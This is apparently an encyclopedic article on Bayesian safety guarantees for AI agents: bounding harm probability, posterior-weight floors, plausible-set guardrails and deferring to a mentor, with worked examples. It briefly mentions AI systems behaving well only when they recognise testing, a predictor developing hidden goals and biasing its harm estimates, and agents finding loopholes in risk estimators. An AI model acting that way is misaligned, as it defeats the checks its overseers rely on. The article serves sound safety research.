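# Bayesian safety guarantees for AI agents: bounding the probability of harm and deferring to a mentor

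## Acting safely without knowing which model of the world is true

A Bayesian safety guarantee is a theorem that limits the probability that an artificial agent will do harm, or bring about something that has never happened before, even though its designers don't know which description of its environment is correct. The agent keeps many candidate descriptions and weights each by how well it has predicted the agent's observations so far. If a description that is still plausible implies that an action is dangerous, the agent drops the action or lets a trusted human choose instead. Most agents in this literature are idealised and would generally need far more computation than any machine could supply.

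### Agents, world models and Bayes' rule

The setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, usually a number between 0 and 1. The interaction history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from the history. The value of a policy is the expected reward from following it, with distant rewards usually counting less than near ones.

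A world model is a hypothesis about the environment that assigns a probability to each possible observation, given the history and the agent's next action. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow a very wide range of world models, including ones in which the rules of the environment change over time. Much of the older theory is limited to environments with a finite set of recurring states, where an agent can learn which actions are safe in each state and repeat them. In a complex environment, the exact same state hardly ever recurs, and if the rules change, an action that was safe last year may not be safe now.

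Before any data arrive, the agent gives each world model a weight, and the weights add up to 1. These weights are the prior. The weights after the agent has seen some data are the posterior, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

posterior weight of a model = (prior weight × probability that the model gave to the data) ÷ (the sum of that same product over all the models)

To see how the rule works, suppose a coin either is fair or lands heads 90% of the time, and each hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/2. The coin then lands heads three times in a row. A fair coin does that with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and the biased coin with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Multiplying each probability by its prior weight gives 0.0625 and 0.3645, which add up to 0.427. The posterior weight of the fair coin is therefore 0.0625 ÷ 0.427, or about 0.146.

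Now suppose that the coin really is fair. Three heads in a row still turn up one time in eight, and when they do, a correct update lowers the weight of the true hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.146. Another three heads would take it below 0.03, whereas two tails straight after the first three heads would raise it to about 0.81. Over a long run of flips the evidence will favour the truth, but an agent has to act in the short run too. If it discarded every hypothesis with a weight below 0.2, it would discard the correct one after three heads. Safety guarantees therefore need a limit on how far bad luck can lower the true hypothesis's weight. With high probability, that weight never falls below a fixed fraction of its prior.

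### Why trial and error fails when a mistake is final

An agent usually finds out which world model is right by trying things. This works well as long as the agent can recover from whatever it tries.

A trap is a situation from which no later action can recover the lost value. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives about the smallest possible example. An agent has two actions, a and b. As long as it takes a, it receives a reward of 1 at every step. If it ever takes b, it moves to a second state and receives 0 forever. An agent that knew this would never take b. But the agent could just as well be in an environment where the two actions are swapped, and before its first move it has no observation that separates the two cases. Whichever action it tries first will reveal which environment it is in, but in one of the two environments that action will also leave it with a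 reward of 0 forever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and give the everyday example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

The standard measure of such mistakes is regret, the value that the agent loses compared with some reference policy. Kosoy compares the agent with the best possible policy, while Plaut and colleagues compare it with a human or other supervisor who may be imperfect. Theorists usually hope for regret that grows more slowly than time, because the average loss per step then shrinks towards zero. A single trap is enough to prevent this. An agent that falls into Kosoy's second state loses 1 at every step from then on, so its total regret grows in proportion to time, and no algorithm can avoid that outcome in both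 versions of the environment.

Learning theory has mostly dealt with traps by assuming them away. Many results concern environments that restart. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) illustrates this with a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash, unlike an agent "with only one car to burn". Other results assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

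A less obvious solution is to change how the agent is scored. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a common standard of long-run success compares the agent with the best policy available from its current situation. Every policy does equally badly inside a trap, so an agent that has wrecked itself counts as optimal by that standard.

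An agent can sometimes make its fatal mistakes in a simulator, but the simulator has to reproduce the details that make the real environment dangerous, and for many tasks nobody can build one that accurate. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give the example of a sales representative who deals with potential clients by email. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation would anticipate everything that clients turn out to want. Kosoy concludes that an agent facing traps needs knowledge that it did not get by experiment. People often have that knowledge, but it is hard to give to the agent because much of it is intuitive and difficult to write down as a formal specification.

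### Why an average over models can hide danger

An agent that is not allowed to experiment freely must rely on its world models, and several will usually fit the data. Yoshua Bengio notes in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that even unlimited passive observation can leave more than one causal model that fits, and these models may disagree about what happens when somebody intervenes. Ordinary training methods tend to settle on one model that fits and ignore the rest, so the resulting system can be confidently wrong, possibly about something lethal.

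Keeping all the plausible models and averaging their predictions is an improvement, but it does not guarantee safety. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains why using a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Each member estimates the probability that a proposed action will do harm. Averaging the estimates gives every member an equal vote, which works if the majority happens to agree with the member who is right, but that member may be in the minority.

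Suppose that nine of ten members estimate an action's risk at 0.1%, and the tenth estimates it at 90%. The average is about 9%, so a rule that forbids actions with an estimated risk above 10% would allow this one. If the tenth member's theory is correct, the real risk is about ten times the average.

The 9% is the right figure to bet on for someone who gives each committee member an equal chance of being right. But it summarizes that person's uncertainty, and the committee wanted an upper bound on the actual risk. Bengio and colleagues get this bound from the most pessimistic member's estimate. Because the committee includes the correct member, the highest estimate cannot be lower than the correct one.

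One mistaken theory that predicts harm can now block a safe action. Every scheme of this kind has this problem of overcaution. Bengio and colleagues reduce it by taking account of each theory's plausibility, measured by its posterior weight. A theory that the data have all but ruled out should no longer be able to block an action. The theories that still can form what one can call the plausible set, and the designer decides how large it is. A larger set is more likely to contain the true theory, but also more likely to contain one that wrongly predicts harm.

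All of this depends on realisability, the assumption that the true world model is among those the agent considers and has a prior weight above zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the same definition and adds that game theorists speak of a prior with a "grain of truth". The weight must be above zero because Bayes' rule updates it by multiplication, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence.

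If the coin actually lands heads 70% of the time, neither of the two hypotheses is true. In the long run, the evidence will still favour the fair-coin hypothesis, and the agent will become nearly certain that the coin is fair even though it isn't.

Cohen and Hutter regard the assumption that the prior contains the true model as innocuous if the agent considers every world model that, roughly speaking, a computer program could express. But nobody can compute with a collection that large. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, state that the prior has to contain the true model or something close to it, and that the posterior has to be feasible to compute or approximate. A short list of possible environments would satisfy both requirements, but in many real settings nobody could write one.

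### Blocking an action and deferring to a mentor

If a plausible model of the world predicts that an action will cause harm, one response is to block the action. Bengio and colleagues do this with a guardrail, a check that runs before each action, estimates the probability of harm, and rejects the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The guardrail can be used with any kind of agent. Someone must supply a notion of harm so that each world model can give a probability for it, but Bengio and colleagues do not require the developer to write that notion as an exact rule. The guardrail can reject actions but cannot propose better ones, and in their experiment a run ends if it rejects every available action.

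The other response is to defer to a mentor, a trusted human or policy that chooses the action in the agent's place. Each such deferral is called a query. A doctor standing by while a machine operates would be a mentor, as would a backup driver. Deferring is attractive because nobody needs to define harm in advance. Cohen and Hutter observe that no designer could list all the bad outcomes in a complex environment, so their agent relies on the mentor for actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict well.

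A mentor who takes over the controls only has to know one safe thing to do, as *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) points out. This requires less knowledge than some older schemes, in which a human overseer watches the agent and has to recognise a catastrophe coming in time to step in. Similarly, most competent drivers get home safely even though they could not list the ways a car can crash.

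An agent could be safe by asking its mentor about everything, but then the mentor would make every decision. Researchers therefore pair a result about safety or performance with one showing that queries become rare as the agent learns.

### A short chronology

Asking for help is an old idea in reinforcement learning. Kosoy (2019) proved a regret bound for an agent that delegates to an adviser in the presence of traps, but only for finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, presented at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2020, also has a finite set of actions, but it allows infinitely many hypotheses and does not assume a finite set of states. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across its plausible world models, and it defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. With a suitable class of models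 and enough pessimism, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given kind.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda applied the same caution to imitation in a paper posted in 2021 and published in 2022. Their agent tries to act as a human demonstrator would instead of pursuing a reward, and its hypotheses are about the demonstrator instead of the environment. How often it asks the demonstrator to act is proportional to how much the plausible hypotheses disagree.

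The paper with the committee followed in 2024, and Bengio and colleagues published it at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. It separates the safety check from the agent, so its theorem is about the probability that a proposed action does harm and does not involve a mentor.

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen described the Golden Handcuffs agent, which becomes cautious by a simpler route than the pessimistic agent. Its prior allows for rewards far below any it will actually receive, so after a run of good rewards it has a lot to lose from trying anything new. It too defers to a mentor when the reward it expects falls too low. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) followed in July from LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit of which Bengio is co-president. Michael Cohen is an author of all five papers from 2020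 onwards, which partly explains why their methods are so similar.

The LawZero paper addresses a problem that the others leave open. In practice, a trained neural network would have to estimate the posterior, and it might develop its own goals during training and bias its estimates of harm to serve them. The paper argues that this is very unlikely if training never rewards the network for the consequences of its predictions. The argument rests on assumptions about how training behaves. LawZero's accompanying announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), states that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or the larger agents that people might build around the predictor.

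## Why the true model keeps a minimum posterior weight

Unlucky observations can lower the true model's posterior weight, but a theorem from Bengio and colleagues limits how far it is likely to fall. If the true model has a prior weight above zero, then for any small probability delta, there is a probability of at least 1 − delta that its posterior weight never falls below delta times its prior weight, however long the agent runs.

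Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.01 and the designer sets delta at 0.05. Then, with probability at least 95%, the true model's posterior weight never falls below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. An agent that considers every model with at least that much weight will probably never leave out the true one. The harm bound and the pessimistic agent both depend on this.

### The inverse weight as a fair bet

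The proof uses the inverse of the true model's posterior weight (1 divided by the weight). This inverse is large when the true model looks implausible.

In the earlier fair coin example, the two hypotheses (fair, or heads 90% of the time) each have a prior weight of 1/2, so the inverse weight of the fair hypothesis starts at 2. If the first flip is heads, the weight falls to 0.357 and the inverse rises to 2.8. If it is tails, the weight rises to 0.833 and the inverse falls to 1.2. Because the coin really is fair, both results are equally likely, and the average inverse is still 2. The same holds for the next flip. From 2.8, another head takes the inverse to 4.24 and a tail takes it to 1.36, and these average 2.8.

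This is no accident of the numbers. Call the average of all the models' probabilities for an observation, weighted by their posterior weights, the agent's forecast. Bayes' rule then gives

new inverse weight = old inverse weight × (forecast probability of what happened ÷ true probability of what happened)

For the first flip, the forecast probability of heads is 0.7 and the true probability is 0.5, so heads multiplies the inverse weight by 1.4. The expected new inverse weight is the sum of each possible result times the true probability of the observation that produces it. The true probabilities cancel, leaving the old inverse weight times the sum of the forecast probabilities. That sum is 1, so the expected new inverse weight equals the old one.

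Some observations may be impossible under the true model but possible under others. These never happen, so they drop out of the sum, and the remaining forecast probabilities add up to less than 1. For example, if the coin has two heads and the rival hypothesis is that it is fair, the first flip is certain to lower the true model's inverse weight from 2 to 1.5. The inverse weight therefore cannot rise on average, though it can fall.

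A martingale is a quantity that stays level on average, and a supermartingale is one that stays level or falls on average. Cohen and Hutter describe the inverse weight as a martingale, while Bengio and colleagues describe it as a supermartingale. Only the supermartingale description holds in general, but the rest of the proof works with either.

### From the bet to the floor

Both papers explain the next step in terms of betting. If a stock's price always equaled one divided by the true model's posterior weight, nobody could expect to profit by buying a share and selling it later, because the price would never rise on average.

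With a prior weight of 0.01, the price starts at 100. An investor buys one share and decides to sell it if the price ever reaches 2,000, twenty times what she paid. If she had a 6% chance of getting there, selling at 2,000 or more would bring in at least 0.06 × 2,000 = 120 on average. The price is never negative, so the other outcomes cannot reduce this. She would therefore expect at least 120 from a share that cost 100, which is impossible. Any chance above 5% leads to the same contradiction. A price of 2,000 corresponds to a posterior weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005, so the weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling that far.

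The formal proof has to deal with the possibility that the investor might wait forever without reaching her target. A short version of the proof in *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on analysing rare events, has her sell when the price reaches the target or at step N, whichever comes first. The 5% limit holds for every N, so it also holds for the whole infinite run.

Statisticians now call the general result Ville's inequality, after Jean Ville, who published it in 1939. Cohen and Hutter cite it as Doob's martingale inequality. It covers every step at once, so it is much more useful to an agent than a limit on the risk at a single step. With only single-step limits, a designer who wanted 95% confidence over a million steps could add up the failure probabilities, but each would have to be below one in twenty million. Ville's inequality gives the same confidence over an unlimited number of steps, and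 the floor stays at delta times the prior.

In general, a cleverer proof could not raise the floor. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two models. The true model gives the first observation a probability delta of being a 1, while its rival gives it a probability of 1. From the second observation onwards, both models describe the same fair coin. Suppose delta is 0.05 and the true model has a prior weight of 0.01. In 5% of cases the first observation is a 1, and the true model's weight drops to about 0.000505. It stays there forever, because no later observation can separate the two models. That weight is barely above the floor of 0.0005, and the drop happens with the full 5% probability that the theorem allows.

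The inequality is also close to exact in most practical uses. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, a 2022 survey, describes it as "quite tight" when time moves in steps. The remaining slack comes mainly from the price jumping past the target instead of landing on it.

An agent in the unlucky 5% cannot tell that it is in that group. In the two-model case, it has updated correctly on everything it saw but is almost certain of the wrong model.

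### Two ways to choose the plausible set

A designer can use the floor on the true model's posterior weight to work out how much caution is enough to keep that model in the plausible set. The amount depends on how the designer builds the set, and the papers use two methods. Both start by ranking the models from highest to lowest posterior weight.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent forms a beta set by adding models from the top of the ranking down until their combined weight exceeds a share beta of the total. An alpha set includes each model whose weight is at least alpha times the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. The alpha set first appeared in the imitation paper by Cohen and colleagues, and Bengio and colleagues use it for their guardrail.

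With five models, an alpha of 0.1 and a beta of 0.95, the two rules work out as follows.

| Rank | Posterior weight | Running total | Weight ÷ running total | In the alpha set? | In the beta set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.111 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.063 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.040 | No | No |

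The beta set must contain the true model if beta is above 1 − w, where w is the true model's posterior weight. The models in the set have a combined weight of more than beta, but without the true model their combined weight could be at most 1 − w. With a floor of 0.0005 on w, beta has to be above 0.9995 to guarantee that the true model is included, so a beta of 0.95 would not be enough.

The running total for the alpha set never exceeds 1, so the set includes every model with a posterior weight of at least alpha. An alpha of 0.0005 is therefore small enough in the running example. Cohen and colleagues state the general result that the probability of the alpha set ever excluding the true model is at most alpha divided by that model's prior weight.

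The alpha set is always finite, even if the agent started with infinitely many models. Each model added makes up at least a fraction alpha of the new running total, so it multiplies the previous total by at least 1/(1 − alpha). The total starts at the weight of the top model and cannot exceed 1, which limits how many models can be added. With an alpha of 0.0005 and a top weight of 0.5, Bengio and colleagues' argument gives a limit of about 1,400 models. The actual maximum is lower, at 1,001, because a model cannot outweigh those ranked above it. The set reaches that size when one model has a weight of 0.5 and a thousand others have 0.0005 each.

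Cohen and colleagues use a simpler limit that holds whatever the top model's weight is. The model ranked n-th cannot weigh more than the average of the top n, so no model ranked beyond 1/alpha can be included. If alpha is 0.0005, the agent never has to consider more than the top 2,000 models.

The beta set is also finite, but its size has no such limit. Suppose one model has half the weight and a million others share the rest equally. With an alpha of 0.0005, the alpha set contains only the top model, while a beta of 0.9995 gives a beta set of about 999,000 models. Both settings give the same 95% assurance about the truth, but the alpha set has far fewer models that could raise a false alarm.

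Both settings depend on the truth's prior weight, which the designer usually doesn't know. If that weight is one in a million and delta is 0.05, alpha has to be 0.00000005, and the limit of 1/alpha rises to 20 million models. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator choose the actions for a while at the start, then using the posterior at the end of that period as the new prior. They argue for this only informally. If half of the models confidently predict one action and half predict another, a single observation nearly doubles the weight of the truth. Fourteen such doublings would take it from one in a million to above 0.01. But if each wrong model makes only one mistake, and each at a different step, they drop out one at a time and the weight of the truth hardly increases.

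In *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) estimate the contents of an urn from balls drawn one by one, without needing to know the true hypothesis's prior weight. They keep each hypothesis as long as its posterior weight is more than delta times its prior weight. By the same theorem, the true hypothesis probably stays in the set at every draw. This test works well for urns, but it would work badly for an agent that acts on its most alarming model, because every hypothesis passes before any data arrive, however far-fetched. The alpha set excludes far-fetched models from the start.

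### When the agent's own actions shape the data

A lower bound of 0.0005 on the true model's posterior weight may seem modest, since one might expect that weight to approach 1 with enough data.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior weight of the true model converges to 1 with probability 1 if the observations are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each one is a fresh draw from the same source. The proof also requires that the models are all different, that they can be listed in a sequence, and that the true model has a prior weight above zero. For example, suppose a fair coin is flipped repeatedly, and the rival hypothesis is that it lands heads 90% of the time. Each tail multiplies the odds in favour of the fair hypothesis by 5, and each head multiplies them by 5/9, so one of each multiplies them by about 2.8. After ten heads and ten tails, odds that began at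 1 to 1 are about 27,000 to 1.

The proof applies a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. Doob showed that if the true model is drawn at random from the prior, the posterior converges on it with probability 1. The only possible exceptions are models with no chance of being drawn, so a model with a prior weight above zero cannot be an exception.

An agent's observations are rarely independent draws from one source, because what it sees depends on what it does. For example, an agent that runs a chemical plant may never have opened a certain valve. Suppose two models agree about everything except that opening the valve is harmless under one and causes an explosion under the other. As long as the valve stays closed, every observation has the same probability under both models, so the ratio between their weights never changes. If the explosion model is true and starts with a weight of 0.01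 against the other's 0.99, its weight will still be 0.01 after a billion observations.

The lower bound still holds in this setting because the proof does not assume independence. It uses only the probability of each observation given everything before it. The bound also holds for any policy, because the world models do not predict the agent's choices, so those choices do not directly affect the weights.

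Whether the agent ever identifies the true model can also depend on chance. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, describes two models that make identical predictions forever if the first observation is a 1, and clearly different ones if it is a 0, so no one can know in advance whether the data will distinguish them. Hutter concludes that, outside well-behaved cases, one should give up on identifying the true model and ask instead whether the predictions become accurate.

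### The Merging of Top Opinions lemma

Predictions do become accurate, in a strong sense. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2007) traces the idea that forecasters come to agree as they see more data back at least to Bruno de Finetti in 1937. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the first general theorem of this kind in 1962. Suppose that whenever one forecaster gives an event a probability of zero, a second forecaster does too. Then the second forecaster gives probability 1 to the two merging, which means that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event, however distant, shrinks to zero as they see more data.

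*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on its usual Bayesian reading, the theorem concerns only what the second forecaster believes. Hutter replaces that forecaster with the true model, so the conclusion is about what actually happens. The other forecaster is the agent's weighted average over all its models. If the true model has a prior weight of 0.01, this average gives every event at least a hundredth of its true probability, so it never gives zero probability to an event whose true probability is positive. The theorem then implies that the average's predictions merge with the true model's.

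A guarantee about the average of the models is not enough for a cautious agent, which acts on its most pessimistic plausible model. Cohen and Hutter's Merging of Top Opinions lemma shows that, for any beta between 0 and 1, the largest gap between the truth and any model in the beta set shrinks to zero with probability 1.

The proof starts from two earlier results. The first is that each model's posterior weight converges. The second, a lemma of Hutter's, is that either a model's predictions merge with those of the true model or its weight goes to zero.

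This argument is nearly complete, but it doesn't cover one case that can arise when the list of models is infinite. Most of the weight might sit on the first model for a while, then move to the second, then the third, and so on forever. Every model's weight would go to zero, yet some model would always have the most weight, and it need not have merged with anything. Cohen and Hutter rule this out by proving that the limits of all the weights add up to 1. If some of the weight kept moving down the list, a group of models with a tiny combined prior would repeatedly hold a fixed share of the posterior. To do so, the group would have to keep predicting far better than the truth. An argument similar to the betting argument shows that this is very unlikely, and less likely the smaller the group's prior.

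So a finite group of models ends up with nearly all the posterior weight, and eventually the beta set contains only models from that group. Each of these models has a posterior weight that converges to a positive limit, so its predictions converge to those of the true model. Because the group is finite, the largest gap between any of their predictions and the true model's also shrinks to zero.

The lemma does not specify when any of this happens. In a simple two-model example from Hutter, the wrong model predicts 1s forever, while the true model predicts n 1s followed by 0s forever. The wrong model makes no visible mistake until the first 0, and n can be arbitrarily large.

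A more serious limit for safety is that, when Cohen and Hutter apply the lemma to their agent, the models' predictions merge only for the policy the agent actually follows. The models can still disagree about actions it never takes. In the chemical plant, the harmless-valve model predicts everything perfectly as long as the valve stays shut. It has 99% of the weight, so with a beta of 0.95 it is the only model in the beta set, and the agent has no reason to leave the valve alone. Raising beta to 0.9995 brings the explosion model back in, but an alpha of 0.0005 would have kept that model in the alpha set all along.

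## Bounding the probability that a proposed action does harm

In the chemical plant, the explosion model has a weight of 0.01, so an alpha of 0.0005 keeps it in the alpha set. When the agent proposes to open the valve, the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues uses the highest probability of harm that any model in the set gives for that action. Their main theorem shows that, with high probability, the actual risk never exceeds this figure during the run.

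### A check before every action

Developers usually look for dangerous behaviour by testing a system before they release it. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio wants the law to require such tests but regards them as spot checks. Tests can reveal bad behaviour, but a system that passes them may still be dangerous. Real use can differ from the test conditions, attackers may try things that the testers did not think of, and a system could behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

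Nobody can go through every possible situation in advance. At run time, however, there is only one situation to consider and usually a limited number of proposed actions. Each time the agent proposes an action, the guardrail goes through these steps:

1. Take the action together with its context, which is the current situation and the history so far.
2. Form the alpha set from the current posterior weights.
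3. For each model in the set, calculate the probability that the action does harm in this context.
4. Reject the action if the highest of these probabilities is above the threshold. Otherwise, allow it.
5. Update the posterior with whatever the agent observes next.

Suppose the explosion model gives a 95% probability of harm from opening the valve, the other model gives 0%, and the threshold is 1%. The guardrail uses the highest probability, 95%, so it rejects the action. The weighted average is 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, or 0.95%, which would pass.

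The guardrail is part of a larger scheme that David Dalrymple, Bengio and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In it, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against the specification. The verifier's result is only as reliable as the world model, because a proof that a plan is safe in the model does not cover dangers that the model omits.

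The world model in this scheme can be a distribution over several hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues use a posterior over many models, so the verifier must account for uncertainty about which model is right. Their safety specification is a variable that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. Their paper is about the verifier and leaves the definition of harm to other work.

### How a model gives a probability of harm

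In a simple environment, the agent observes the full state of its surroundings, and whether harm occurs depends only on the state that follows its action. Each model then gives

probability of harm = the sum, over all possible next states, of (probability that the action leads to that state × probability that the state is harmful)

For example, a model might predict that opening the valve has a 70% chance of having no effect, a 25% chance of causing a small leak and a 5% chance of causing a large leak. If one in ten small leaks is harmful and every large leak is, the probability of harm is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.075.

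The first factor in the formula comes from the model's account of how the plant works. The second can come from a fixed rule, or the agent can learn it from data labelled to show whether harm occurred. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that a language model with knowledge of human preferences could supply it, "although perhaps unreliably".

A specification in ordinary language is often ambiguous. If the plant's operators tell the agent not to pollute the river, they might mean that it should discharge nothing at all or only that it should stay within the legal limit. The agent can include each reading in a different world model and give weight to both. As long as both models are plausible, the guardrail applies the stricter reading, which protects the operators from an agent that has confidently settled on the wrong meaning. However, if the agent never observes evidence of what they meant,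 the stricter reading keeps its weight indefinitely, and the agent may keep refusing discharges that the operators would have accepted.

### Three bounds

The main theorem, Proposition 4.5 in the published paper, bounds the true probability of harm by the highest probability given by any model in the alpha set. If alpha is smaller than delta times the true model's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − delta, this bound holds at every step and for every action in every context.

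This holds because an alpha this small keeps the true model in the set throughout the run with probability at least 1 − delta, and the highest prediction in the set is then at least as high as the true model's.

The bound covers every action at once. As long as the true model stays in the set, no amount of searching will turn up an action that is riskier than its estimate. If the theorem instead allowed a separate 5% chance of error for each action, an agent that searched through thousands of actions could find some for which the bound was wrong. This protection relies on an exact posterior. Bengio warns that with an estimated one, an agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

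Proposition 4.3 gives a weaker bound, which uses all the models and needs no alpha set. With probability at least 1 − delta, at every step and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ the largest value, over all models, of (posterior weight × predicted probability of harm) ÷ (delta × prior weight of the true model)

This holds because the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm over all the models is at least as big as the true model's product. Dividing the true model's product by its posterior weight would give the true probability of harm. That weight is unknown, but it is probably at least delta times the true model's prior weight, so dividing the largest product by delta times that prior weight probably gives a number at least as big as the true probability of harm.

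Proposition 3.3 applies only when the observations are independent draws from the same source. With such data, the true model eventually has more posterior weight than any other and keeps its lead. The proposition uses this fact instead of the weaker lower limit on the weight. Its estimate is the probability of harm predicted by the model with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. With probability 1, after some point this estimate is never below the true risk.

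Once the true model has the most weight, a rival can match its product only by predicting at least as much harm. If the true model has a weight of 0.6 and gives a 30% probability of harm, its product is 0.18. A rival with a weight of 0.2 would have to give a 90% probability to match that. Before the true model has the most weight, the rule can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose a false model has a weight of 0.9 and gives a 1% probability of harm, while the true model has a weight of 0.01 and gives 80%. The products are 0.009 and 0.008, so the rule picks the false model and estimates the risk at 1% when it is actually 80%. The proposition doesn't specify how many observations it takes for the true model to gain the most weight.

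### The bounds in one worked case

Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.01. One model with a posterior weight of 0.001 gives an action a 40% probability of harm, and a few heavier models that share the rest of the weight predict no harm. The average probability of harm is then 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004.

If delta is 0.05, the true model's weight probably stays at or above 0.0005. The weak bound is 0.0004 ÷ 0.0005 = 0.8. For the strong bound, alpha has to be just under 0.0005, so the alarming model is in the set and the bound is 0.4. The table shows how both bounds depend on the chance of failure the designer accepts.

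| Delta | Lower limit on the true model's weight | Weak bound | Strong bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.0020 | 0.2 | 0 |

A weak bound of 4 is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The strong bound stays at 0.4 until delta is large enough to exclude the alarming model, then drops to 0. A designer who accepts a 20% chance that the bound fails would therefore treat the action as harmless, while one who accepts only 10% would treat it as very dangerous.

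If the alarming model is true, the action's risk is a thousand times the average, but if one of the others is true, the guardrail has blocked a safe action. Under the posterior, the odds are 999 to 1 that the action is safe, so the guardrail will often be overcautious if many actions have an alarming model of this sort.

The rule from Proposition 3.3 also gives 0.4 here, because only one model has a product above zero. But suppose that a model with half the total weight now predicts harm with probability 0.001 instead of zero. Its product is 0.0005, which is larger than the alarming model's 0.0004, so the estimate falls from 0.4 to 0.001 even though the evidence of danger has increased slightly. The strong bound is still 0.4.

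The weak bound's main problem is that it doesn't tighten as the agent learns. Suppose the true model ends up with nearly all the weight and gives an action a 0.1% probability of harm. The strong bound is then also 0.1%, but the weak bound is 0.001 ÷ 0.0005 = 2. An action would pass a 1% threshold only if its true risk were at most five in a million. The weak bound's advantage is that it requires only the posterior and a search for the largest product. Bengio and colleagues note that approximating the alpha set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

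### What the guarantee covers

Even when the strong bound holds, an action that passes the check can have a probability of harm up to the threshold, and the risk accumulates over repeated actions. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if every action in a run of 25 had a 10% chance of doing harm, the chance of at least one harm would be about 93%.

A designer who cares about the whole run can use a simple limit:

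probability of harm during the run ≤ delta + (number of actions × threshold)

The delta covers runs in which the true model drops out of the set, and the rest of the bound covers the risk from each action in the other runs. With delta at 0.05, a threshold of 0.002 keeps the total for 25 actions at or below 10%. Keeping the same total for a million actions would require a threshold of one in twenty million. The risk of each action would then have to be below that under every model in the alpha set, including models with a weight of only one in two thousand. A long run therefore makes overcaution much worse, unless the agent has many actions that are almost perfectly safe under all plausible models.

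All three bounds also assume realisability, meaning that the agent's class of models includes the true one. The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* accepts the proofs but objects that nothing is left of the guarantee if this assumption fails. In the chemical plant, if opening the valve corrodes a pipe and no model includes corrosion, every model may give harm a probability of zero and the guardrail will let the action through. The post argues that confirming the presence of the true model would take the same knowledge of the world that the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. This is a serious objection to relying on the theorem in an open-ended setting, but a weaker one in a small environment whose possible rules somebody can list.

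### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in an environment small enough for a computer to calculate the posterior exactly. They used a version of the multi-armed bandit that has ten arms and can explode. In the standard problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a random reward.

Each arm has ten features, each randomly 0 or 1, which the agent can see. A hidden random list of ten 0s and 1s determines which features add to the reward. An arm's mean reward is the number of positions where both the arm and the hidden list have a 1, and each pull adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible hidden lists is a world model. The agent gives them all the same prior weight, so the true list starts with a weight of about 0.001. Because the same hidden list applies to all the arms, pulling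 one arm also gives evidence about the others.

The agent chooses arms partly at random but favours those with high expected rewards. The bandit explodes if a single reward exceeds a fixed level, which Bengio and colleagues set at the mean reward of the best arm, averaged over random bandits. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous, which is meant to imitate a situation where a user's goal, such as maximising profit, conflicts with safety. An episode ends after 25 pulls, or earlier if the bandit explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

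The explosion level is about 4.1, so an arm with a mean reward of 2 has a 1.7% chance of exploding on each pull. The chance rises to 13% for a mean of 3, 45% for a mean of 4, and 81% for a mean of 5.

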